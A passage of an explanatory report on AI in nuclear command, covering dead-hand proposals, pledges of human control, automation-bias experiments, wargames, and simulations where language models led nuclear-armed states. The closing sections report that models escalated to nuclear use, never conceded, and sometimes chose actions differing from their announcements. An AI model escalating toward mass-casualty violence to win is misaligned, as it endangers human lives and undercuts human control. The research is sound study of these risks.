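Soviet designers planning the wider command system decided that an unauthorized launch should be about as unlikely as a catastrophic asteroid collision, but nobody could have tested a system to that standard.

### The proposal for an American dead hand

In 2019 two American defense specialists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued on the website War on the Rocks that the United States needed a dead hand of its own. They feared that hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles would leave a president too little time to detect an attack, choose a response and send the order. They suggested an AI system that could do all of this quickly, using responses that leaders had chosen in advance.

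A system that has to act before incoming weapons destroy the command network would be riskier than Perimeter. It could not wait for explosions, so it would depend on the kind of warning data that was false in 1979 and 1980.

The United States can also largely avoid the deadline, because a president who trusts the submarines can wait. Lowther and McGiffin could fairly reply that submarines cannot retaliate if nobody is left to give the order or no radio is left to send it. But that is an argument for better-protected communications and a clear line of succession, which would also help a president who wanted to wait.

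The proposal got little official support. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, then head of the Pentagon's AI center, wanted AI almost everywhere in the armed forces, but he said that year that nuclear command was the one area where he would pause. In 2025 he warned, in a passage Kimball quotes, that merging many data sources "may create false confidence in the information" that reaches leaders.

### What the promises of human control cover

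The Pentagon describes a person as "in the loop" if a weapon can engage only targets that a person has selected and authorized. A person "on the loop" can stop the weapon, but it does not need their approval to act. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects statements on human control from all nine nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea.

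| State | Commitment | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2026 treaty report: a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions | The information behind the decision and the carrying out of the order |
| Britain, France | 2022 joint paper with the United States: human control and involvement in actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions | The same |
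| China | 2024 statement with the United States: human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | The decision |
| Russia | 2026 treaty report: human judgment plays a "decisive role" in the nuclear field | Everything in general, nothing in particular |
| India | 2026 statement: decisions on nuclear weapons stay under human control | The decision |
| Pakistan | Support for human control over decisions, and for the broader 2024 Seoul document | The decision, and the information behind it |

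The US, British and French wording is better than most because it covers "informing" the decision, which includes the warning and advice that come before a leader says yes or no, as well as the decision itself. However, an official who glances at an AI summary and passes it on might satisfy it.

According to GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment*, 60 of the 100 countries at a summit in Seoul in September 2024 adopted a pledge of human control over both informing and making decisions about the use of nuclear weapons. China did not sign. Two months later, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed a narrower principle, human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said this did not come from a fear that either country was about to hand its weapons to AI, as The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024)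 reports. He called it "a good place to start". The commitment ruled out something that apparently neither government was planning, but it still has some value because a later leader would have to break a public promise to reverse it.

In section 1638 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out the president's nuclear decisions. A false warning that misled the president would not breach that principle, because people would still carry out the order.

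Governments were less willing to accept a common demand. The UN General Assembly's Resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems and urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies to ensure this. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations, the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea were among those that voted against it. The other nuclear-armed states abstained, according to RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore.

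Four of the states that voted no had promised human control. Their votes do not show that they intend to break that promise, since nuclear powers have long resisted other countries' attempts to regulate their weapons, and the resolution also asks for disclosure. The United States and Russia also opposed a more general resolution on military AI, which passed in committee by 166 to 5, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

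The latest understanding between the United States and China is vaguer still. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes beyond the 2024 statement because it covers conventional war. But it would probably not cover a few drones shooting at each other, which is the kind of clash that would start a flash war. Bessent described the agreement in a CNBC interview, and neither side has explained how it would work, as Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

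At a UN conference on 4 December 2026, the 75 countries that have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on the nine nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine had boycotted the conference, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

None of these commitments includes inspections, and governments have not agreed on what human control means. Russia opposes putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" into agreements because international law does not define them. Satellites that can photograph a missile silo cannot show what software processes a radar's data. Kimball proposes keeping AI in warning systems physically disconnected from launch authority. Rivals could not easily verify that either, but each state could check its own compliance.

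### Human approval of a bad warning

Even if every promise is kept and a president personally approves any launch, the president would still be relying on the warning. Brzezinski was a human in the loop on the night of his false alarm, but he knew only what Odom had told him by telephone.

Agahi distinguishes between detecting a launch and judging whether it is a real threat, which requires political and military context. Software may become excellent at detection without improving much at judgment. Petrov made this kind of judgment in 1983 when he reasoned about the small number of missiles. If developers built such reasoning into a program, a leader might receive one figure, stated with confidence, that mixes sensor readings with political guesswork, and have no time to separate them.

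The Nuclear Threat Initiative asks what human control would mean if AI left people so little time to decide that they had to rely on it to keep up. A government could reach this point without ever deciding to give a machine authority, because each step would look like a sensible improvement in speed.

One partial safeguard would be to let software flag a warning as possibly false but not confirm it. A program that detected a faulty sensor could delay the response, but people would disregard a program's report of an attack until they had checked separate data. This would slightly raise the chance of ignoring a real attack. A country with survivable submarines can accept that risk, but one whose missiles are all in known locations may feel unable to.

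### Would a leader ever delegate a launch?

Singer argues in AI Frontiers that no government is likely to give the launch decision to a machine, now or later, partly for technical reasons. An enemy could fool an AI system by manipulating its data, and no two nuclear-armed sides have ever fought a nuclear war that could provide training data. These are real obstacles to building a machine that judges a crisis as a president would, but they matter less for a dead hand, which needs only a few sensors and a simple rule.

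Singer's political argument is stronger. He argues that presidents would not let an AI choose a Supreme Court justice, so they will not let one start a nuclear war, and that voters would punish any president who tried. Autocrats are even more reluctant to share power. In China, authority over nuclear weapons belongs to the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party. Singer thinks Biden and Xi agreed so easily because they were giving up an option neither would have considered.

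He adds that armed forces have little use for such a machine. AI is valuable for repeatedly finding hidden launchers, hitting them and checking whether the strikes worked, whereas nuclear weapons are mostly for large targets that planners chose long ago.

History partly supports him. For decades, an attack from missile submarines near the coast could have left a president only a few minutes to respond, yet no president is known to have automated the response. Soviet leaders considered an automatic mode for Perimeter but did not adopt it.

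But leaders have delegated launch authority when they feared dying before they could use it. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower authorized some senior commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack had cut them off from him. The Soviet reserve command post and North Korea's law reflect the same fear. These cases weaken Singer's claim that leaders always keep the decision for themselves, though they do not refute him, because the leaders delegated to people rather than machines. A dictator who expects a decapitating strike might trust a machine more than his generals to carry out his last order.

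Singer writes that hypersonic weapons could cut the time for a decision from between 15 and 30 minutes to less than 10, because they maneuver around sensors and so escape detection for longer. Lowther and McGiffin proposed automation because of the same time pressure. If Singer is right about how little time would remain, some frightened government may find their proposal more attractive than he expects.

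So "never" seems too strong. The prediction probably holds for the United States and China, at least while both are confident that some of their weapons would survive an attack. It is least reliable for countries with small arsenals and vulnerable leaders, and for retaliation rather than first use. Singer also says that leaders would not blindly follow an AI's advice against their own judgment. That is likely, but a leader woken at night with a few minutes to decide may not have formed a judgment yet.

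### Shootdowns in 1988 and 2003

Armed forces have relied on automated defenses in combat for decades. One failure often cited in this debate occurred on 3 July 1988, when the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship had been fighting Iranian gunboats, and its crew mistook the airliner for an attacking F-14 fighter. The Navy's investigation found that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly tracked the plane as climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending. The captain decided to fire less than four minutes after learning of the possible threat.

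The computer had the right data, but frightened people misread them. The failure came from the humans in the loop, not from machines reacting to each other. The war also did not grow after the shootdown. Iran accepted a UN ceasefire in its war with Iraq about two weeks later, and some historians think the shootdown contributed, because Iranian leaders believed that the United States was entering the war against them.

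The Patriot air defense system made the opposite kind of error during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In March a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen. In April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, and a Patriot then shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. The operators had learned to trust a largely automatic system and had little time or information to question it.

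An incident that occurred between those two shootdowns looks more like the start of a flash war. A Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, the aircraft's warning receiver alerted the pilot, and the pilot fired a missile that hit the radar. Nobody was hurt. One automated system had provoked a response through another, and the pilot had only seconds to think. It stopped there because both belonged to the same armed forces and officers could sort it out by radio, whereas two hostile forces would have had more reason to keep shooting.

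### India and Pakistan in May 2025

The 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan is the best test so far, because both countries have nuclear weapons and both used drones in large numbers. On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 civilians in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and struck nine sites on 7 May, and Pakistan shot down some of the Indian aircraft. Over the next two days both sent drones across the border. India's drones included Harops, which can circle over an area and dive on a radar by following its signal. On 10 May each side hit the other's air bases, and that afternoon they agreed to a ceasefire.

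Automated systems did face each other in this crisis, at least in the narrow sense that radar-hunting drones flew against air defenses. But the crisis moved more slowly than those systems operate. India waited 15 days before its first strikes, and each larger step followed a decision by political or military leaders. The drones may have made it easier to keep attacking, since neither side risked a pilot, but no public account shows that an exchange between machines caused another round of attacks.

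Entanglement was more worrying, because one of the bases that India struck, Nur Khan, is close to the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association warns that autonomous weapons with AI-enabled targeting might hit nuclear-related infrastructure, and adds that India "launched such an attack" in 2025. It offers no source, and Indian officials denied hitting a suspected nuclear storage site. It is well established that India hit a base near a nuclear headquarters, but not that it meant to threaten Pakistan's nuclear forces or used AI to pick the target. On the morning of the strike, Pakistan's military announced a meeting of the body that controls the country's nuclear weapons, and the defense minister then denied that one had taken place. An ambiguous strike followed by a nuclear signal is close to what the theory predicts, but people ordered the strike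 and sent the signal.

The fighting lasted four days, and neither country is known to have let its weapons attack without orders on a large scale. The case shows that two nuclear powers can use many drones against each other without a flash war, but it does not show what would happen if both had given their machines more autonomy.

### The war between the United States and Iran

The US military used AI more extensively in the 2026 war than in any previous war, according to the South China Morning Post. Palantir's Maven system was among those it used, analyzing data from many sources and recommending possible operations. Singer reports in AI Frontiers that US forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks, and Israel thousands more. The US average was about 360 targets a day, or one every four minutes. Many teams could work in parallel, so we can't tell from this rate how long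 anyone spent on a target, but the high rate explains why commanders wanted software to sort targets.

Iran, too, used AI to help track and target ships and US helicopters, and it fired thousands of drones and missiles. The fighting became a contest in which Iranian crews tried to launch hidden weapons before circling American drones could find and destroy them. Singer cites a military analysis that called it a "90-second war" lasting several months.

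This is the clearest case yet of automated systems speeding up both sides of a war, and it does not fit the theory well. The two sides had thousands of very fast exchanges, with no sign that these caused the war to grow. In terms of the earlier worked example, the cycle was quick, but each round was not much larger than the one before. Governments had decided to start the war and had already chosen a very high level of violence, so machines had less room to raise it by accident.

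On 28 February a mistaken strike on an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Agahi treats it as an example of the danger of relying on AI-generated assessments without properly checking the intelligence behind them. The case shows that a person's approval is a poor guarantee against error when the underlying information is wrong, but it does not show that software caused the error, since armed forces hit schools by mistake long before AI.

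The war provides little evidence about how military automation might lead to nuclear war, because Iran had no nuclear weapons. The United States and Israel could attack radars and command posts without worrying that Iran would take this as the start of a nuclear strike, and Iran could not respond by putting nuclear forces on alert. In a war with North Korea, Russia or China, an error like the one that destroyed a school at Minab might destroy a nuclear command post, and the government attacked would have to decide whether the strike was deliberate.

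## Experiments on how people respond to military automation

Petrov doubted his computer's warning in 1983, while the Patriot crews trusted theirs in 2003. Two cases can't show which reaction is more common, so researchers have put similar choices to thousands of people. Experiments also let them change only the machine, which is impossible in a real crisis.

### Trust in a computer's advice

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to judge whether partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy. Each person had seven or ten seconds to look at an aircraft and decide. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from either an AI program or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the adviser had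 been tested extensively or was still being tested, and whether the advice was right.

People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Those with a little knowledge and experience of AI were the most willing to follow it, with an estimated 25% chance of switching, compared with 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

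The pattern fits the prediction in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that automation bias will become less likely as people gain experience with AI. But the experiment compared different people at one time, so it doesn't show that any given officer would become more careful with experience. Taking advice and changing an answer can also be reasonable for someone who is nearly guessing. In the practice rounds, people correctly identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five, and guessing would have averaged 2.5.

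A later experiment tested people closer to those who would use such systems. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The analysis used only the easier rounds, in which people could check the advice against the picture. When the AI was wrong, the estimated chance of switching to its answer was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group, after adjusting for age, sex, skill at the task and attitudes to AI.

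The cadets also responded more to how much testing the adviser had been through. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when it had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when it had not. The young members of the public changed theirs at nearly the same rate in both cases, 11.7% and 11.4%.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that military training reduces automation bias. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had made AI much more familiar. Fewer than half of the invited cadets finished the survey, and those who did may have been unusually interested or conscientious. The cadets were also students in their early twenties, with no experience of running a warning center.

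Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, which would make distrust far more common than excessive trust. That figure is probably misleading, because the AI was right in only about half of the rounds, so 45% would mean that people rejected roughly nine in ten correct recommendations. The totals suggest that the count includes people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

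They also cite the USS Vincennes incident as a real case of too little trust in automation, but the ship's crew seem to have misread the computer under stress rather than distrusted it.

### What too much or too little trust does to a false alarm

An officer who trusts the computer too much lets a false alarm through, while too little trust can lead the officer to dismiss a real attack. When the officer agrees with a false alarm, the next person in the chain may treat that agreement as separate evidence, although it only repeats the computer's error. Distrust can also make a false alarm worse if a colleague mistakenly telephones to report missiles and the officer disbelieves the computer, which correctly shows none.

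How much an officer should trust a warning system also depends on the political situation. Suppose a system detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, only about one alarm in 1,000 is real. In a crisis so severe that the daily chance of an attack is one in 100, about 91% of alarms are real. An officer should therefore almost always disbelieve the system's alarms in peacetime and would usually be right to believe the same system in the crisis, although launching on an alarm would still carry about a 9% chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake.

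Neither experiment tested this kind of judgment, because the AI's advice was equally likely to be right or wrong in both. The cadets' habit of giving more weight to a well-tested system is sensible for identifying aircraft, but it could mislead an officer in a warning center, where nearly all peacetime alarms would be false, even from a good system.

Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. This supports the earlier concern that people would be more likely to believe the few false alarms that a better warning system still produced.

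### A nuclear threat carried out by a computer

In the aircraft experiments, the machine only gave advice. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, studied what happens when a leader claims to have let a machine decide whether to launch.

Schwartz and Horowitz started from an old problem in nuclear strategy. A threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would probably destroy the country that made it. Strategists compare this to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that an automated launch system could work like throwing out the wheel, because the prospect of retaliation would not stop a computer from launching unless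 someone had programmed it to take retaliation into account.

Their scenario is set in 2030, after Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version, Putin would decide whether to carry out the threat, while in the other, Russian AI would launch automatically if early warning detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. Both versions state that British and US intelligence had confirmed the order.

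Schwartz and Horowitz ran the experiment three times. The table shows how responses to the automated threat differed from responses to the human one.

| Sample | Belief that Russia would carry out the threat | Willingness to back down | Fear of an accidental launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the British public, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher | Higher: 20% strongly opposed defying Putin, against 10.9% | More than 13 points higher |
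| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
| 117 members of parliament, October 2024 | No difference, at about 39% for both | Support for defying Putin about 9 points lower | No significant difference |

The argument is that automation makes the threat more believable, and that people who believe it are more willing to back down. Only the first experiment found both effects. The 2024 public survey left out a sentence stating that a computer would make the final decision, and the effect on willingness to back down was too uncertain to count as a finding. The members of parliament were more willing to back down even though they didn't think a launch was any more likely.

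Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimate when a computer was in charge, since nobody can bargain with it, and so preferred the safer choice. The politicians may also have thought that an unprecedented automated threat would give them a better excuse to offer voters. Another possibility is that some guessed what the researchers were testing, since each politician read both versions. The difference amounts to about ten people out of 117, so repeating the experiment with other politicians would be more useful than any of these explanations.

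If the effect is real, it gives an aggressive state a reason to automate. A government that has seized territory could tell its opponents that trying to take it back would trigger a launch that nobody could stop. Schwartz and Horowitz expected such a threat to do long-term harm by increasing support for military spending and for keeping nuclear weapons, but the first experiment found no significant change in either. They wrote in War on the Rocks that states "may be tempted" to build such systems despite the danger.

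Leaders may have more incentive to claim they have such a system than to build one. Respondents read that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was on, but a real government would struggle to prove this without exposing its nuclear command. Schwartz and Horowitz think even an uncertain claim could work. If so, a leader could gain much of the benefit by bluffing and keep the ability to stop a launch.

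A real system like the one in the scenario would be extremely dangerous. In the first experiment, between 42% and 47% of respondents still supported defying Putin, depending on the version they read. If a government defied him, the machine would carry out a threat its owner had hoped never to carry out. Unlike Perimeter, the system would also act on a warning alone.

### Machine speed in a wargame

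In a wargame, players act as commanders or officials in an invented crisis. RAND, an American research organization, used one for its 2020 report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. The players changed how much autonomy their weapons had in order to show resolve, which is the logic of the Estonia experiment applied to conventional weapons. The speed of the autonomous systems then led to inadvertent escalation.

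RAND also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at interpreting signals between rivals, especially attempts to calm a conflict. A commander who gives weapons more autonomy in order to look determined may therefore make them less able to detect that the enemy is backing down.

This wargame comes closer than the other studies here to testing the idea of a flash war, but it is weak evidence. RAND calls the report exploratory. A single game can't show whether the same players would have escalated without the machines, and the imaginary weapons behaved as the people running the game thought real ones would. The result makes a flash war plausible but doesn't show how likely one is.

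### Losing a drone or losing a crew

*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) compared responses to two versions of a crisis that differed only in whether a downed US reconnaissance aircraft had a crew. Lin-Greenberg divided 28 people with national security experience into seven teams and gave each team 30 minutes to plan a US response. Four teams were told that an uncrewed Predator drone had been shot down. The other three were told that the US had lost a similar aircraft and all four of its crew members.

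All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes, and none of the teams that lost a drone did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, there would have been only a 1 in 35 chance that the three teams recommending strikes were the three that had lost a crew. That is a notable result for so few teams, though one unusually aggressive or cautious team would have weakened it.

The discussions help explain the difference. Players who lost a drone joked about it, and one team agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator." An Army colonel whose team had lost a crew said, "The gloves are off." But the drone teams still worried that doing nothing would invite more attacks, so they proposed diplomatic protests, sanctions or a show of force. One team wanted fighter jets to escort future drones, which would have put pilots back in danger.

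Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 US military officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when its pilot had been rescued, so anger over deaths can't fully explain the difference.

Two real incidents fit the same pattern. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. This comparison is less controlled than the wargame, since the jet was the second provocation and Russia may have been reacting partly to that.

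These findings support the hope that uncrewed weapons can keep responses small. But in another of Lin-Greenberg's wargames, players were more willing to shoot at drones when they expected little retaliation. RAND similarly found that crewed forces might be better at deterring an attack.

### A rival with unknown AI

*Algorithmic Stability*, a study by the Washington research institute CSIS, found little sign that AI changed how people handled a crisis. In a game held in early 2023, 29 players with at least ten years of national security experience advised a fictional nuclear power whose rival was threatening its ally. The researchers scripted the rival's moves, which escalated from pressure to limited strikes and then to wide conventional attacks, including on early warning radars. Only one of the two groups of players knew how advanced the rival's military AI was.

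The groups did not differ significantly in overall strategy, choice of targets or estimates of nuclear risk. But after the wide conventional attacks, the players who did not know about the rival's AI chose a significantly stronger conventional response. They argued that hitting harder could end the war sooner and make up for what they didn't know. The players who knew about the AI chose more limited strikes and tried to leave the rival a way out.

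CSIS's conclusion that AI "does not pose risks on its own" goes well beyond what the game tested. Both groups faced a rival with AI, so comparing them can only show the effect of knowing about the rival's AI. With about 15 players in each group, the study could also have missed a moderate difference. The researchers want future games to include a rival without AI, which would be a much better test.

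Players who knew about the rival's AI discussed attacking or deceiving its decision systems to slow the war down and give people time to respond. Others worried that cutting the rival's communications would leave its software working from old information and giving worse advice. An attack meant to slow the war could therefore speed it up.

### Why the wargames disagree

RAND's game suggests that machines speed up escalation, Lin-Greenberg's suggest that they dampen it, and the CSIS game found little effect on most choices. Much of this disagreement disappears once we distinguish uncrewed weapons from autonomous ones. Lin-Greenberg's players showed restraint because nobody had died and they had half an hour to discuss what to do. Both conditions still hold with a remotely piloted drone, but an autonomous weapon that returns fire within seconds leaves no time for discussion, and RAND's players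 lost control in that situation.

A state could therefore get much of the calming effect of drones without letting them shoot back on their own. It would be at a disadvantage in battles where a few seconds decide who survives. But in a tense standoff between nuclear powers, losing some drones will often be better than having them retaliate automatically.

In the CSIS study, players who knew less about the rival used more force, so secrecy about military AI may be dangerous. This was one significant result among several comparisons in a small study, so it needs to be replicated. If it holds, rivals could benefit from telling each other roughly where they use AI, even without disclosing how the software works.

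### Low stakes and few leaders

Participants in these experiments risked nothing, and Lin-Greenberg accepts that low stakes and short games may make players bolder than they would be in a real crisis. The bias could also run the other way, since real deaths and exhaustion might make commanders angrier than any player. The comparisons between groups are probably more reliable than the absolute numbers, because low stakes affect both groups. The politicians' estimate of a 39% chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons is a poor guide to what they would believe in a war, but the difference between their responses to the two threats may still be informative.

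The shortage of leaders among the participants is harder to overcome. Few of the 117 members of parliament were nuclear specialists, and none took part as the person who would give the order. In the United States the president alone makes that decision, and one president's temperament could matter more than an average difference of nine percentage points. There is even less evidence on Russian, Chinese, Indian, Pakistani and North Korean officials. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed members of the public in Russia and China, but none of these experiments tested the people who run nuclear forces there.

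No experiment reproduces a ten-minute decision about a real attack. The aircraft test allowed only seconds but involved no danger, the wargame teams had half an hour to plan a conventional response, and the politicians answered a questionnaire. Researchers can't ethically make people believe that missiles are about to kill them. The closest substitute is the record of the false alarms of 1979 and 1980.

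Armed forces could run a better test than outside researchers can. They could include incorrect AI assessments in some of their warning crews' drills and record how often officers accept them, with and without separate sensor data. Drills would still not reproduce the fear of a real attack warning, but they would test the officers who do this work on the task itself. The armed forces would have to keep the drill data out of the live warning system, which NORAD failed to do in November 1979.

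## Nuclear crises simulated with language models

Researchers can put a language model, the kind of AI program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, through hundreds of simulated nuclear crises, which they can't do with a president. Since 2024 several groups have had such models lead or advise nuclear-armed states in simulations. The results give some evidence of how good a model's advice might be in a real crisis. Games between two models are also the closest thing to a public test of how machines on opposing sides respond to each other.

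### The studies of 2024

Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put five models in charge of eight invented nations. According to a summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most of the models escalated. The escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern, and in rare cases it ended in nuclear use. Futurism's *Drop 'Em If You Got 'Em* quotes a line from an unmodified version of GPT-4 that became famous: "We have it! Let's use it." In a policy brief for Stanford's AI institute, HAI, Rivera's team also cited a 2021 finding that wargames with heavy computer automation had been more likely to lead to nuclear use.

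Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers shifted when the scenario changed. The players had no nuclear options, so the study provides no direct evidence about nuclear use. None of the later studies described here compares models with humans.

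### Payne's tournament

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, ran the best-known nuclear simulation so far, described in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

The two invented states loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had 1,944 nuclear warheads, and the other had 347 but a much larger army. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do, and then privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time.

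The models chose from a menu of 30 options, with complete surrender at one end and a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centers at the other. Payne gave each option a number that the models never saw. Announcing that nuclear weapons were "under consideration" counted as 125, a first tactical strike as 450 and full strategic war as 1,000.

The scoring explains much of what followed. The side that chose the more violent option generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two moves, and a large enough lead won the game. The outcome counted as mutual destruction only if both sides launched a full strategic attack on the same turn. A side could therefore win by destroying the enemy's cities, without facing retaliation from submarines at sea.

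Each model made 14 appearances, counting its game against itself as two. The table shows the share of these appearances in which the model reached each level at least once.

| Model | Nuclear signaling (125 or higher) | Tactical use (450 or higher) | Strategic threat (850 or higher) | Strategic war (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
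| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Nuclear moves seldom made an opponent retreat. After a move at the signaling level or above, the other side de-escalated 25% of the time.

The outcome also depended heavily on which models played each other. In a scenario about holding an alliance together, GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signaling. A government that had tested GPT-5.2 only this way would have concluded that it was very cautious. But in the same scenario, the game between GPT-5.2 and Claude reached a nuclear strike on a homeland military base, and the game between Claude and Gemini reached strategic threats within 16 turns. These are single games, but they illustrate a point from the theory of interacting machines, that a state can't tell whether its own system is safe without knowing what the system will face.

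### What the 95% figure counts

This study is best known for the figure of 95%. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* reported at least one nuclear detonation in 20 of the 21 games. By June, Singer had written in AI Frontiers that the models had reached for the nuclear trigger "95% of the time".

Payne writes that states used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games, counting every game in which either side reached level 450 or higher. But that range includes two options in which no weapon goes off, which the menu describes as a threat against major cities (850) and a final warning (950). Payne mentions three times when a state made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If those were three separate games in which nobody used one later, the share of games with actual use would fall to 17 of 21, or 81%.

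The counts also include moves that Payne's software randomly made more violent to simulate accidents. A model that chose a nuclear threat at level 350 could be recorded as having carried out a strike.

Singer's wording is further off, because it turns a share of games into a share of decisions. A critical post on the forum LessWrong, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that no model took actions at the tactical level or above more than 11% of the time. The two figures are compatible, because an average game had about 16 turns, and so about 32 decisions. If each decision independently had a 9% chance of reaching that level, 95% of games would include at least one such decision.

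King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), gives the 95% figure for two different results. The headline refers to games in which both sides made nuclear signals, but Payne, quoted later in the release, applies the figure to tactical nuclear use.

Even the 81% figure means that the models used nuclear weapons in most of their crises, whereas no government has used one in war since 1945. However, full strategic war occurred only three times, and in only one of those cases did a model, Gemini, choose it.

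### The effect of a deadline

Nine of the games had no deadline, only a maximum of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. Many of these ended early because one side gained a winning lead; otherwise, whoever held more territory at the deadline won. GPT-5.2 reached level 450 or higher in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one. It lost all four of its games without deadlines against other models but won six of its eight games with them. In a contest over mineral deposits, it was behind on the last turn, reasoned that there was "no future turn to recover", chose a tactical nuclear strike and won.

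This looks like the "use it or lose it" pressure that strategists worry about, and Payne concludes that a model which seems restrained in one setting may be dangerous in another. That warning is sound, but the evidence that deadlines were the cause is weaker, because the games with deadlines also had more alarming scenarios. In one, the briefing stated that the enemy was about to launch and that failing to act first meant "certain destruction". Another told each leader that "all options must be considered" when the alternative was national annihilation. Payne accepts that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. Running each scenario both with and without a time limit would separate them.

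The effect also appeared in only one of the three models. GPT-5.2's average move rose from 78 to 200 on Payne's scale, but Claude's rose only from 187 to 198 and Gemini's fell slightly.

A deadline in a game also differs from one in a missile attack because nobody can retaliate after the last turn, so a player risks nothing by striking then. A president with ten minutes to decide would still face the consequences after the ten minutes were up.

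### Why no model conceded

Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model chose any of them in any game. Models sometimes reduced the violence, but the mildest move any of them made was to return all forces to their starting positions, which accounted for about 7% of choices.

Payne suggests that training may teach models how to escalate but not how to yield, or that models treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, attribute this behavior to the texts models learn from. The classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to accept defeat when the alternative is nuclear war. Governments also publicly overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while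 officials express their doubts in private, so those doubts don't appear in the training data.

A simpler explanation is that the game discouraged concessions. Territory went to whoever made the more violent move, and several briefings warned that backing down would bring disaster, so conceding would not have helped a model win. People might have refused too, but Payne had no human players for comparison, a gap criticized in an unsigned blog post, *Did Kenneth Payne's nuclear AI study fuel a credibility crisis for Anthropic?* The absence of concessions is therefore weak evidence about what models would advise when a compromise could help their side.

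### Accidents that only one side knew about

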